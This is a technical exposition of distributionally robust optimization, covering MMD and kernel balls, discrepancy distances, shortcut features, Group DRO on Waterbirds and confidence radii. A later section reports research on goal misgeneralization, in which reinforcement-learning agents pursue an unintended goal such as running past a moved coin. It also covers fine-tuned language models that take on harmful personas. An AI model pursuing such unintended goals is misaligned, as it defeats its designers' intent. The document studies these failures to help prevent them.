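The Gaussian MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical, but it can be small when they contain different inputs that are close together. The uniform population between 0.5 and 4.5 has an MMD of only 0.016 from the four-point sample, compared with a total variation distance of 1. Staib and Jegelka proposed MMD balls partly because they can contain a continuous population with a radius that shrinks quickly as the sample grows, in any number of dimensions.

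Far from the sample, the MMD behaves more like total variation. Suppose 10% of the probability comes evenly from the four training points and goes to a single input:

| Destination of the 10% | MMD | Order-1 Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 0.080 | 0.15 |
| x = 5 | 0.107 | 0.25 |
| x = 6 | 0.120 | 0.35 |
| x = 7 | 0.123 | 0.45 |
| x = 10 (shift C) | 0.123 | 0.75 |
| x = 1000 (shift D) | 0.123 | 99.75 |

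The MMD in this table is 0.1 · √(0.513 + 1 − 2c), where 0.513 is the average kernel value between sample points and c is the average kernel value between the new input and the sample points. At x = 7, c is about 0.003, so moving the new input farther out has almost no effect on the MMD.

A ball of radius 0.15 therefore contains C and D but neither A nor B. Increasing the radius to 0.266 would include A, but it would also let 21.6% of the probability move to x = 1000. This is only slightly better than the 25% allowed by a total variation ball just large enough to include A.

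### A bounded kernel lets some probability go anywhere

The same problem arises with every kernel for which k(x, x) is at most some number M at every input. Each bump k(x, ·) has norm √k(x, x), so a mean embedding, as an average of bumps, has norm at most √M. Now take a Huber mixture of the centre P and any distribution R:

Q = (1 − m) · P + m · R

The embedding of Q is the same mixture of the two embeddings, so

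MMD(P, Q) = m · ‖μ_R − μ_P‖ ≤ m · 2√M

A ball of radius e therefore contains every such mixture with m up to e/(2√M), wherever R puts its probability. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* to show that the robust loss over an MMD ball of radius 2√M · m is infinite if contamination with share m can make the expected loss infinite. If inputs have no upper limit, the four-point model has an infinite robust loss at every positive radius, as it does with total variation.

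For the Gaussian kernel, M is 1, so a ball of radius 0.15 lets at least 7.5% of the probability move anywhere. Because this kernel is never negative, the bound on ‖μ_R − μ_P‖ improves from 2 to √2, which raises the guaranteed share to 10.6%. In the example, 12.2% can actually move to a distant input. Zhu and colleagues point out that a Gaussian ball of radius 2 contains every distribution. A radius of 1.23 is enough for a ball around the four-point sample.

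The problem remains when the ball is learned from data. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) starts from several source distributions, such as data from several hospitals, and finds a ball that encloses their mean embeddings. The same proof applies at whatever radius the method finds, if the centre is a mixture of the sources and the kernel is bounded.

### Changing the kernel or limiting the inputs

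The bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)) sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The next table compares Gaussian kernels at three bandwidths with the distance kernel (abs(x) + abs(y) − abs(x − y))/2, which is unbounded.

| Kernel | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.707 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.266 | 0.183 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
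| Gaussian, bandwidth 10 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.141 |
| Distance kernel | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.262 | 3.16 |

At bandwidth 0.1, the kernel treats any two different inputs in the example as almost wholly unlike, so shift B is the furthest from the sample, as it is under total variation. At bandwidth 10, a ball of radius 0.07 contains A, B and C but not D. However, the ball also allows about 5% of the probability to lie at x = 1000 or any greater distance. Widening the kernel increases the distance at which the discrepancy levels off, but it still levels off.

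With the distance kernel, moving a share m of the probability a long distance L produces an MMD of about m · √L. A ball of radius 0.36 contains A, B and C and allows only about 1.1% of the probability at x = 1000. But the loss from that share grows like m · L, which is proportional to √L at a fixed radius. The four-point model's robust loss is therefore still infinite without a limit on inputs, whereas it is finite with an order-1 Wasserstein ball.

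Bounding the inputs makes the robust loss finite, but the bound largely determines its value, as with a total variation ball. If x cannot exceed 10, a distribution in a ball of radius 0.15, using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, can put about 12% of its probability at x = 10, which gives a mean loss of 3.41.

Common rules for setting the limit can fail badly. Chen and colleagues consider inputs with d features, where d is at least ten. One feature is 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and every such input is equally likely. Each feature has standard deviation 1/√d, so a box of three standard deviations around the mean reaches only 3/√d, which is less than 1, and contains none of the data. Their method fits the shape of the range on one part of the data and chooses its size on another, so that the range contains a stated share of the training population with a stated confidence. With 1,000 points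 for the second step and 95% confidence, the largest share it can certify is about 95.7%.

Chen and colleagues designed this range for contamination sets, but it could also limit a kernel ball. Because the range describes only the training population, one fitted to inputs between 1 and 4 could easily exclude x = 10, and with it the feared shift C. Anyone worried about new kinds of input therefore needs outside knowledge to set the range.

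### The kernel norm of the loss as a penalty

Staib and Jegelka prove that, if the loss function ℓ belongs to the kernel's function space,

robust loss ≤ mean training loss + e · ‖ℓ‖

The expected loss under Q is the inner product of ℓ and μ_Q, so the increase over the training loss is the inner product of ℓ and μ_Q − μ_P. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most ‖ℓ‖ times the MMD, and the MMD is at most e.

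The bound holds with equality only at the embedding μ_P + e · ℓ/‖ℓ‖, which may not be the embedding of any probability distribution. Suppose a model fails mainly near x = 4, with loss exp(−(x − 4)²/2). This loss is a single Gaussian bump, so its norm is 1, and its mean over the training points is 0.438. At radius 0.266 the bound is 0.704. The embedding that attains it corresponds to the sample plus an extra 0.266 of probability at x = 4, which makes the total probability 1.266. For other losses, it would require negative probability at some inputs. At radius 0.7 the bound is 1.138, although this loss never exceeds 1.

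Staib and Jegelka also study a support-preserving version, in which Q may only reweight the training points. The weights must then sum to 1, and at radius 0.266 the robust loss in this example is 0.631. The unrestricted robust loss therefore lies between 0.631 and 0.704. When the bandwidth is very small, the restricted version is the same as a Pearson chi-square ball. At bandwidth 0.1, the smallest radius that includes shift A is 0.289, and the original four-point model's robust loss at that radius is 3.15, the same as with the chi-square ball.

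The norm bound is useless for some simple losses. A constant loss has the same mean under every distribution, but its Gaussian kernel norm is infinite. Kuhn and colleagues derive the corresponding penalty for an order-1 transport ball from the steepest slope of the loss, so the penalty for a constant loss is 0. Chen and colleagues note that a bounded kernel's space contains only bounded functions, so the norm bound can't be used for an unbounded loss either.

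The penalty applies to the norm of the loss rather than the norm of the model. For kernel ridge regression, which fits a function f from a kernel space under squared error, Staib and Jegelka's analysis suggests penalising the norm of f² instead of the usual norm of f. On synthetic data, the new penalty gave lower error when well tuned and appeared less sensitive to being set too low.

### Kernel DRO: covering the loss with a smooth function

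Zhu and colleagues' Kernel DRO avoids the requirement that the loss belong to the kernel space. It looks for a constant f₀ and a function f in that space whose sum is at least as high as the loss at every allowed input:

robust loss = minimum over f₀ and f of f₀ + average of f(xᵢ) + e · ‖f‖

subject to ℓ(x) ≤ f₀ + f(x) for every allowed x

Any such cover gives an upper bound on the robust loss, because the expected loss under Q is at most the cover's expected value under Q, and the expectation of f can rise by at most e · ‖f‖. Zhu and colleagues prove that the lowest such bound equals the robust loss under mild conditions, including that the range of inputs is closed and bounded. Setting f₀ = 0 and f = ℓ gives Staib and Jegelka's bound. In the last example, the constant cover f₀ = 1 lowers the bound at radius 0.7 from 1.138 to 1.

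The cover has to hold at every allowed input, and there are usually too many to check. Zhu and colleagues give an example where enforcing it only at the training points fails. The sample is the single point 0, and the loss is 0 up to a distance of 1 from the origin and then rises with slope 1. Checking only x = 0 gives a robust loss of 0. But the ball contains a distribution with half its probability at x = 2, where the loss is 1, so the true robust loss is at least 0.5.

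Enforcing the cover at a finite list of points limits the uncertainty set to distributions on those points, so the choice of points determines which unseen inputs training accounts for. Nemmour and colleagues call the exact problem intractable in practice and use only the observed points. They prove that the resulting error shrinks as the sample grows, but only for the population that produced the data.

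For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues draw new candidate inputs at each training step and adjust the model and the cover together whenever the loss rises above the cover. They tested this on images of the digits 0 and 1, with a radius of 0.5 and candidates drawn from boxes that let each pixel of a training image change by up to 0.5. If the kernel was Gaussian, a ball of that radius lets at least a quarter of the probability go anywhere in the allowed range, so the choice of boxes mattered a great deal. Under attack, the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly. Adversarial training held up best against large perturbations but did worst on unchanged images, and Kernel DRO came between the two.

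### Test functions taken from the models

A kernel's test functions need not have anything to do with the models under consideration. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, instead build them from disagreements between models. For a loss L and a class H of models, their discrepancy distance is

disc(P, Q) = maximum over h and h′ in H of abs(E_P[L(h(X), h′(X))] − E_Q[L(h(X), h′(X))])

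If L never exceeds B, the discrepancy is at most B times the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts. The discrepancy can be much smaller than this bound, and can even be 0 between different distributions. Suppose the models are lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The disagreement between any two models is then a multiple of x², so the discrepancy depends only on each distribution's mean of x². That mean is 7.5 for the four-point sample, so a distribution with all its probability at √7.5, about 2.74, has discrepancy 0 from it.

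Mansour and colleagues use the distance to adapt to a known deployment population, not to train against a worst case. Given unlabelled deployment inputs, their algorithm reweights the labelled training points to make the discrepancy as small as possible. Reweighting cannot supply labelled examples for the missing tenth of shift C. Their guarantee also depends on how closely the best model for training agrees with the best one for deployment, which cannot be measured from unlabelled data. In *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) replaced the fixed weights with weights that can depend on the model, and their method outperformed the earlier algorithm in several experiments. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) adds that their method relies on a less conservative discrepancy, computed over only some of the models.

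Fang, Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to robust training by using the models' own losses as test functions. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution under which no model's mean loss rises by more than ε and the mean squared size of the inputs stays below a limit. If the only model is the one with loss x, ε is 0.75 and the limit is 17, the set contains A, B and C but not D, whose mean squared input is about 100,000.

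The set shrinks as the model class grows. Adding the model with loss 0 at the training points and 5 elsewhere excludes B, because B raises that model's loss by 5. For each of the two models, the set still contains a distribution that raises its loss by the full 0.75, so their robust losses are 3.25 and 0.75. These are the training losses plus 0.75, so robust training ranks the two models as ordinary training does. The ranking can change only if, for some model, the set contains no distribution that raises its loss by the full ε.

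Fang, Cheng and colleagues mainly address errors in estimating the training population, including from heavy-tailed or corrupted data, and report strong results on inventory and regression problems of this kind. Adding nearly the same constant to every model's loss helps little when the feared shift should change which model is best.

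## A worked case: a shortcut that the training data never contradicts

A classifier can score well in training by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. Researchers call this a shortcut or spurious feature, and they call the feature that determines the label the core feature. Suppose a classification task has one core feature c and one shortcut s. Both features and the label y take the values 0 and 1, each label makes up half the data, and c always equals y. In training, s differs from y in a fraction ε of the examples, which we call counterexamples. In the deployment we fear, s differs from y half the time, so a classifier that uses only s has a 50% error rate, while one that uses only c makes no errors.

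### The cost of the shift when counterexamples exist

The shift multiplies the probability of counterexamples by 0.5/ε and the probability of all other examples by 0.5/(1 − ε). With these density ratios, the two divergences are

KL = ½ · ln[1/(4ε(1 − ε))]

Pearson chi-square = 1/(4ε(1 − ε)) − 1

| Counterexamples in training | Density ratio of a counterexample | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
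| 5% | 10 | 0.83 | 4.26 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2.76 | 249 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

If the training data contains no counterexamples to the shortcut, no reweighting of it can represent a deployment distribution that does contain them. Counterexamples can be missing by chance. If they make up 0.1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

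Even a ball that contains the shift may favour the wrong classifier. The shortcut is often easier for networks to learn than the core feature, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that it gets easier as its correlation with the label strengthens. Suppose that 5% of training examples are counterexamples to the shortcut. One classifier always follows the shortcut, so its training error is 5%. Another uses the core feature and is wrong on 8% of examples, whether or not the shortcut matches the label. At deployment their error rates are 50% and 8%. But over a chi-square ball of radius 4.26, just large enough to contain the deployment distribution, their robust error rates are 50% and 64%. Robust error therefore ranks the two classifiers in the same order as ordinary training error, in line with the proof by Hu and colleagues.

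Reweighting whole groups avoids this. If each combination of label and shortcut is a group, the shortcut classifier's error rate is 100% in its worst group, while the other classifier's is 8% in every group.

### Group DRO on Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained neural networks this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups the designer defined. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so the robust loss is the highest average loss of any group. During training, the algorithm adjusts the group weights gradually, because switching to the worst group at every step can make training unstable.

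For one of their tests, they built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. According to *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and 184 show landbirds on water. These counterexamples make up 5% of the training set, as in the first row of the table above.

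The next table gives accuracy in percent for the group on which each model did worst.

| Regularisation | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

With standard regularisation, both networks fit every training image, so both objectives are close to their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does no better than ordinary training in this case. Their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, fit this conclusion, since both methods reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. Their Waterbirds results do not, because Group DRO scored 17 points higher there.

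With stronger regularisation, the network can no longer fit every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. Ordinary training leaves errors in the rare groups because they contribute little to the average loss, and adding regularisation made it much worse on those groups. Group DRO cannot lower its objective by leaving errors there, because its objective is the loss on the worst group.

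Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

They also compared Group DRO with fixed weights that give every group equal influence. After a wider search over training settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for fixed weights and 91.4% for Group DRO. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never". Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% for fixed weights, lower than the 66.4% for ordinary training, and 77.7% for Group DRO.

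These gains depend on knowing the group of every training image. Someone must therefore already suspect that the background matters, and each group must contain at least a few images to reweight.

### Full agreement and the symmetry between the features

Without the counterexamples, half of the training examples have c = s = y = 1 and the other half have c = s = y = 0. A transport ball can still contain the feared deployment, because flipping the shortcut on half of the probability produces it. At order 1, the transport distance to that deployment is at most half the distance between an example and its copy with the shortcut flipped. It is exactly half if labels cannot change, because half of the probability must end up with a shortcut that differs from its label.

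But robust training does not necessarily favour the core feature, even when the ball contains the shift. If flipping either feature moves an example the same distance, a classifier that uses only the shortcut has the same robust loss as one that applies the same rule to the core feature. To prove this, let T(c, s, y) = (s, c, y), which swaps the two features of an example and keeps its label.

1. The features agree in every training example, so T leaves the sample unchanged.
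2. Both features cost the same to flip, so swapping the features at both ends of a move leaves its cost unchanged.
3. Take any distribution Q in the ball, with a plan that produces it from the sample. Swapping the features at both ends of every move gives an equally expensive plan, which produces the swapped distribution TQ. The ball therefore contains TQ as well.
4. The shortcut classifier has the same loss under Q as the core classifier has under TQ.
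5. Every loss that one classifier can have in the ball is therefore also possible for the other, so their highest losses are equal.

Whenever the ball contains the feared deployment, it also contains its mirror image, in which the shortcut always equals the label and the core feature is right half the time. The sample fits both equally well.

The same argument applies to any uncertainty set that treats the two features alike. Finite-slope divergence balls do, because a divergence does not depend on how the points are named. For example, a total variation ball of radius 0.5 contains the feared shift but gives both classifiers a robust error rate of 50%. A kernel ball also treats the features alike if its kernel does.

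A transport ball can therefore favour the core classifier over the shortcut classifier only if its designer assigns a lower transport cost to changing the shortcut feature than to changing the core feature. Nothing in the training data supports that choice. The next table shows its effect at order 1, assuming that the cost of flipping both features is the sum of the costs of flipping each. Each radius is just large enough for the ball to contain the feared shift.

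| Classifier | Error under the feared shift | Robust error: both flips cost 1, radius 0.5 | Robust error: shortcut costs 0.5, core costs 2, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Core only | 0% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Both, with a coin toss if they differ | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Both, following the core 80% of the time if they differ | 10% | 40% | 10% |

If flipping either feature has the same cost, the best of these classifiers uses both, because an adversary must flip both to be sure of causing an error. Even when the cost is four times as high for the core feature, a classifier that sometimes follows the shortcut has a lower robust error than one that never does. The core classifier's robust error falls to 0 only if the designer rules out changes to the core feature.

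Robust training can therefore increase reliance on a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* for linear regression with two core features and three spurious ones. When the adversary's budget limited the sum of the changes or their Euclidean length, a larger budget made the model rely more on the spurious features, because using more features forced the adversary to spread its budget. When the budget limited only the largest change to any feature, the adversary could change every feature by the full budget, and reliance grew only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. In tests on five image benchmarks, they also found that twenty adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

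Later work narrows this finding. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied a core feature and a shortcut, each normally distributed within each class. When the shortcut was only moderately correlated with the label, training on perturbations with a limit on the largest change reduced reliance on it. When the correlation was very strong, this training helped only if the core feature separated the two classes easily. The experiments used synthetic data, so it is unclear how often real images meet these conditions.

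A designer who does know which features matter can build that knowledge into the cost. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* assigns a higher cost to changes along directions identified as predictive from outside sources, such as related datasets. In linear regression, this penalizes coefficients in those directions less. In the two-feature example, where only the sum of the two coefficients affects the fit, a Euclidean cost with equal flip costs would split the weight equally. If the core feature's flip cost is four times the shortcut's, the split becomes 16 to 1 in favor of the core feature. The method also uses data from the target population to tune how heavily it relies on the outside knowledge, but this tuning cannot detect a mislabelled shortcut if the two features always agree in that population.

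### Information that separates the features

Instead of choosing costs in advance, one can look for data in which the features disagree. Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that background predicted the label perfectly. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. Train one network with two output heads. Both must fit the training labels, but their predictions on unlabelled deployment images should be statistically independent.
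2. Obtain labels for a few deployment images on which the heads disagree most, 16 in the main experiments, and keep the more accurate head.

Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 47.1% for Group DRO. Group DRO did no better than guessing because it had no counterexamples to reweight. Skipping the first stage and applying only the second to two independently trained models gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, because both models tended to learn the same shortcut.

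The unlabelled images show that two rules fit the training data, but not which rule is right. A few labels can settle this. With four labelled deployment images, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128. A person can also choose without any deployment labels by looking at which part of a training image each head uses, because they already know that the bird matters and the background does not.

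In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train the models one after the other. The second model must fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. They prove that, for the two-feature distribution above, if the first model uses one feature, the second learns to use the other. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the features occur in new combinations.

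In one experiment, every handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour at test time. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, and the better of the two models reached 90.2%. Another experiment joined a picture of a digit, the shortcut, to one of a car or truck. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, no better than chance. The two-model method scored 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but only 58.0% with unlabelled images of other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if telling the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than learning another useful feature, because the second model can then disagree with the first on the unlabelled data without learning the core feature.

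### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity affects reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how a model can acquire an unintended goal.

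Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. If every deployment level has a randomly placed coin, those 2% reduce the KL divergence from infinity to about ln 50, or 3.9. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent still coped with coins anywhere.

Sometimes the training reward does not even determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than colour, but the goal in every training level was both yellow and a line, so the reward was consistent with either aim.

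A small share of counterexamples is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze where the intended goal usually coincided with a simpler one. In one kind, the mouse was meant to reach the cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the intended goal only when mazes that separated the two goals made up about 10% of training for two of the kinds, and about 1% for the third. They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and such mazes make up no more than a share ε of training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can come within ε of the best possible average reward.

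The paper's alternative is close to distributionally robust learning. An adversary chooses levels with high regret, where the agent gets much less reward than the best possible agent would. If the adversary minimized reward instead, it could choose levels where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, which are useless for training because every agent gets zero reward. Regret on those levels is also zero, so maximizing regret avoids them.

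The results depended on whether the adversary could only reweight levels or also create new ones:

- One adversary stored and replayed high-regret levels from the training distribution. In the maze with cheese in the corner, this gave correct behaviour with 1% of separating levels, but it could do nothing when there were none.
- Another adversary also edited levels. When its edits could separate the two goals, for example by moving the cheese, it prevented the wrong goal even if the original training levels never separated them.

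The editing adversary succeeded partly because the simulator gave the correct reward in every new level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. For photographs, the equivalent would be someone who pastes waterbirds onto land and confirms that the label is still "waterbird". Estimating regret can also go wrong. In mazes with keys and chests, the editing adversary with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

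*CoinRun* (2023) tested an intermediate case, in which the agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. The agent learned to pursue the coin. As with the unlabelled images, exposure to the new combinations helped even without labels or rewards.

### Shortcuts in language models

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reproduces the two-feature problem in text. It starts from restaurant reviews and keeps only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that do not. The resulting 4,038 training examples include no counterexamples, and the model learns to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appears. Its pretraining text presumably included complaints about ambiance, but it still learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. A separate test set contains 4,279 reviews that break the pattern.

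The shortcut can also be a trait that every training example shares. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers fine-tuning data in which every example both teaches a task and expresses a persona. Nothing in such data separates learning the task from adopting the persona, so the persona can appear in answers to unrelated prompts. Examples that express a harmful persona can cause broad misalignment, but a version presented as teaching material does not. The paper proposes to identify the persona without labels and stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on it. By the symmetry argument, the fine-tuning examples alone cannot determine which of the two traits to remove, so that preference must come from elsewhere, such as the pretrained model or an assumption about what personas look like.

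Shortcuts also affect how often a model refuses to answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) fine-tuned models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data made the models refuse less often and answer less accurately about people they had learned about. Refusal is therefore a less reliable safeguard when a shortcut leads to a plausible answer.

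Training on examples where many known shortcuts fail may help a model avoid unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models that process both images and text on varied examples where a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy improved on shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary examples. Adding ordinary examples to the fine-tuning data recovered much of that loss but reduced the gain on examples with misleading shortcuts.

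## Set the radius and see what it guarantees

A radius can allow for sampling error, which is the difference between the observed points and the population that produced them, or for a change in the population before deployment. More data reduces sampling error but not the later change, so the two need different radii and different evidence.

### The containment argument

The robust loss is the maximum loss over the uncertainty set, so the deployment loss cannot exceed it if the set contains the deployment distribution. For random samples, Staib and Jegelka state that if the set contains the population with probability 1 − δ, the robust loss bounds the population loss with at least that probability. The argument does not depend on the model, so the bound holds for every model at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

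A divergence ball restricted to the observed points never contains a continuous population, so Staib and Jegelka conclude that this argument cannot certify performance on new data. However, bounding one model's loss does not require the ball to contain the population. The ball only needs to include a distribution under which that model's expected loss is at least as high as under the population. Suppose the population is uniform between 0.5 and 4.5 and the model's loss at x is x, so its population loss is 2.5. If a sample's mean loss is 2.45, putting slightly more weight on the larger points raises it to 2.5, even though the reweighted sample is still not a continuous uniform distribution.

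### Empirical likelihood

How large must the ball be for such a reweighting to exist? Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, answers this with empirical likelihood, a method due to the statistician Art Owen. For a fixed model and n independent draws, it works as follows:

1. Give point i the weight wᵢ and compute the product of all the values n · wᵢ. The product is 1 for equal weights and lower for any others.
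2. Among all weights that give the population's mean loss, find those with the highest product, R.
3. Owen's theorem states that, if the loss has a finite variance, the distribution of −2 ln R approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as n grows. Such a variable is below 3.84 in 95% of cases.
4. The quantity −2 ln R is 2n times the reverse KL divergence of the reweighted sample from the original one. In about 95% of large samples, a reverse KL ball of radius 3.84/(2n) therefore contains a reweighting with exactly the population's mean loss.

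The population loss then lies between the lowest and the highest mean loss in the ball. This holds even for a continuous population.

Lam compared the two ways of setting the radius on a seller's problem with a fixed order of 30 units. Demand took one of k values, and each of 1,000 trials used 30 observations. A radius large enough to contain the whole distribution 95% of the time uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, because k − 1 probabilities are unknown. The resulting interval covered the true expected loss in 99.6% of trials with five possible values and in every trial with ten or more. The other radius, which uses one degree of freedom, gave coverage close to the intended 95%. When demand was continuous, coverage was 91.9% with 20 observations and 94.4% with 80, so it fell slightly short of the large-sample prediction in the smallest samples.

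Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend the result to a wide range of smooth divergences. For a one-sided 95% bound, the Pearson chi-square radius is 2.71/n. Since the robust loss over a small chi-square ball is the mean loss plus √(radius · variance), the bound is

mean loss + 1.645 · standard deviation / √n

This bound is the usual upper confidence limit for a mean. With 10,000 draws, a mean loss of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, the radius is 0.00027 and the bound is 2.518. The gap between the bound and the mean loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of how many features the inputs have.

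### Large deviations

A different argument shows that the bound can't be made much tighter. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, look for the lowest estimate of expected loss that is rarely too optimistic. They assume a finite number d of possible outcomes and require the probability that the true loss exceeds the estimate to shrink at least as fast as exp(−rn), whatever the population. Among all continuous functions of the observed frequencies that meet this requirement, the robust loss over a reverse KL ball of radius r gives the lowest estimate for every sample.

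This is because, by Sanov's theorem, the probability that n draws from a population P produce frequencies close to those of a given sample is roughly exp(−n · D), where D is the reverse KL divergence of P from that sample. A population outside the ball would produce such a sample with probability below exp(−rn), so the estimate can safely exclude it. A population inside the ball would produce it more often, so an estimate below the expected loss under that population would be too low too often.

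Van Parys and colleagues also show that the failure probability is at most (n + 1)ᵈ · exp(−rn) at every sample size n. With four outcomes and 10,000 draws, r must be about 0.0040 to bring this limit below 5%. This radius is about 30 times the reverse KL radius from the large-sample theory, and it raises the bound in the example from 2.518 to about 2.60.

Their ball is the standard reverse KL ball, which has a finite recession slope and can include outcomes that the sample missed. Van Parys and colleagues consider this an advantage over the ordinary KL ball, since a rare outcome can easily be absent from a finite sample. The explicit bound requires finitely many outcomes, but *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* (Van Parys, 2022) gives a version for continuous losses on a closed and bounded range of inputs. In that version, the probability that the true loss exceeds the estimate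 by any fixed amount also shrinks at rate r.

### Models chosen after seeing the data

Empirical likelihood gives a guarantee for one model fixed in advance, but training picks a model using the same data. The earlier model with loss 0 at the training points and 5 everywhere else has a robust loss of 0 over any ball of reweightings, but its loss on a continuous population is 5. The bound fails because the model's zero-loss points came from the sample, so this does not contradict Owen's theorem. If those points had been fixed before sampling, the draws would almost surely have missed them, and the loss on the sample would have been 5.

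Lam therefore derives a larger radius that makes the bounds hold for all models in a class at once. The class must be simple enough for the central limit theorem to apply to all its losses together. One sufficient condition is that the loss changes at most in proportion to a change in the parameters. A network of fixed size may meet that condition, but the result holds in the limit as n grows, so we can infer little from it about a sample that the network can fit perfectly.

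In a related result, Duchi and colleagues prove that the lowest robust loss training can reach is an asymptotically exact upper bound on the lowest population loss any model in the class can reach. The model that training selects may have a higher population loss than this minimum.

Staib and Jegelka's objection is therefore strongest for flexible models. With a simple model class and plenty of data, a divergence ball gives valid and nearly optimal bounds. For a large network with zero training loss, we still need a guarantee that does not depend on how the model was selected.

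### Shifts within the population's support

These bounds apply to the population that produced the data. To cover a shift away from that population, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) keeps the radius fixed as the sample grows. The target is then the worst-case expected loss over a divergence ball around the population, and the worst-case loss over the ball around the sample estimates it.

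For example, suppose the population is uniform between 0.5 and 4.5, and deployment multiplies the density by 1.5 above x = 2.5 and by 0.5 below it. The Pearson chi-square divergence is 0.25, and the mean loss of the model with loss x rises from 2.5 to 3.0. Over a ball of radius 0.25 around the population, the robust loss is 2.5 + √(0.25 · 1.333), or 3.08. With a sample of 10,000, the estimate of this robust loss has a standard error of about 0.012. The ball around the sample does not contain the deployment distribution, but as the sample grows, its robust loss still approaches 3.08, which is a valid upper bound on the deployment loss of 3.0.

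The speed of convergence depends on how steeply the divergence penalises large density ratios. If φ(t) grows like tᵏ with k > 1, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the trained model's robust loss on the population approaches the lowest possible one at a rate of about

n^(−1/max(2, k/(k − 1)))

apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For Pearson chi-square, k is 2 and the rate is n^(−1/2). For k = 1.25 it is only n^(−1/5), so multiplying the amount of data by 100 reduces the error by a factor of about 2.5. A lower k allows larger density ratios at the same radius, and the robust loss then depends more on rare, high losses that a sample shows only occasionally.

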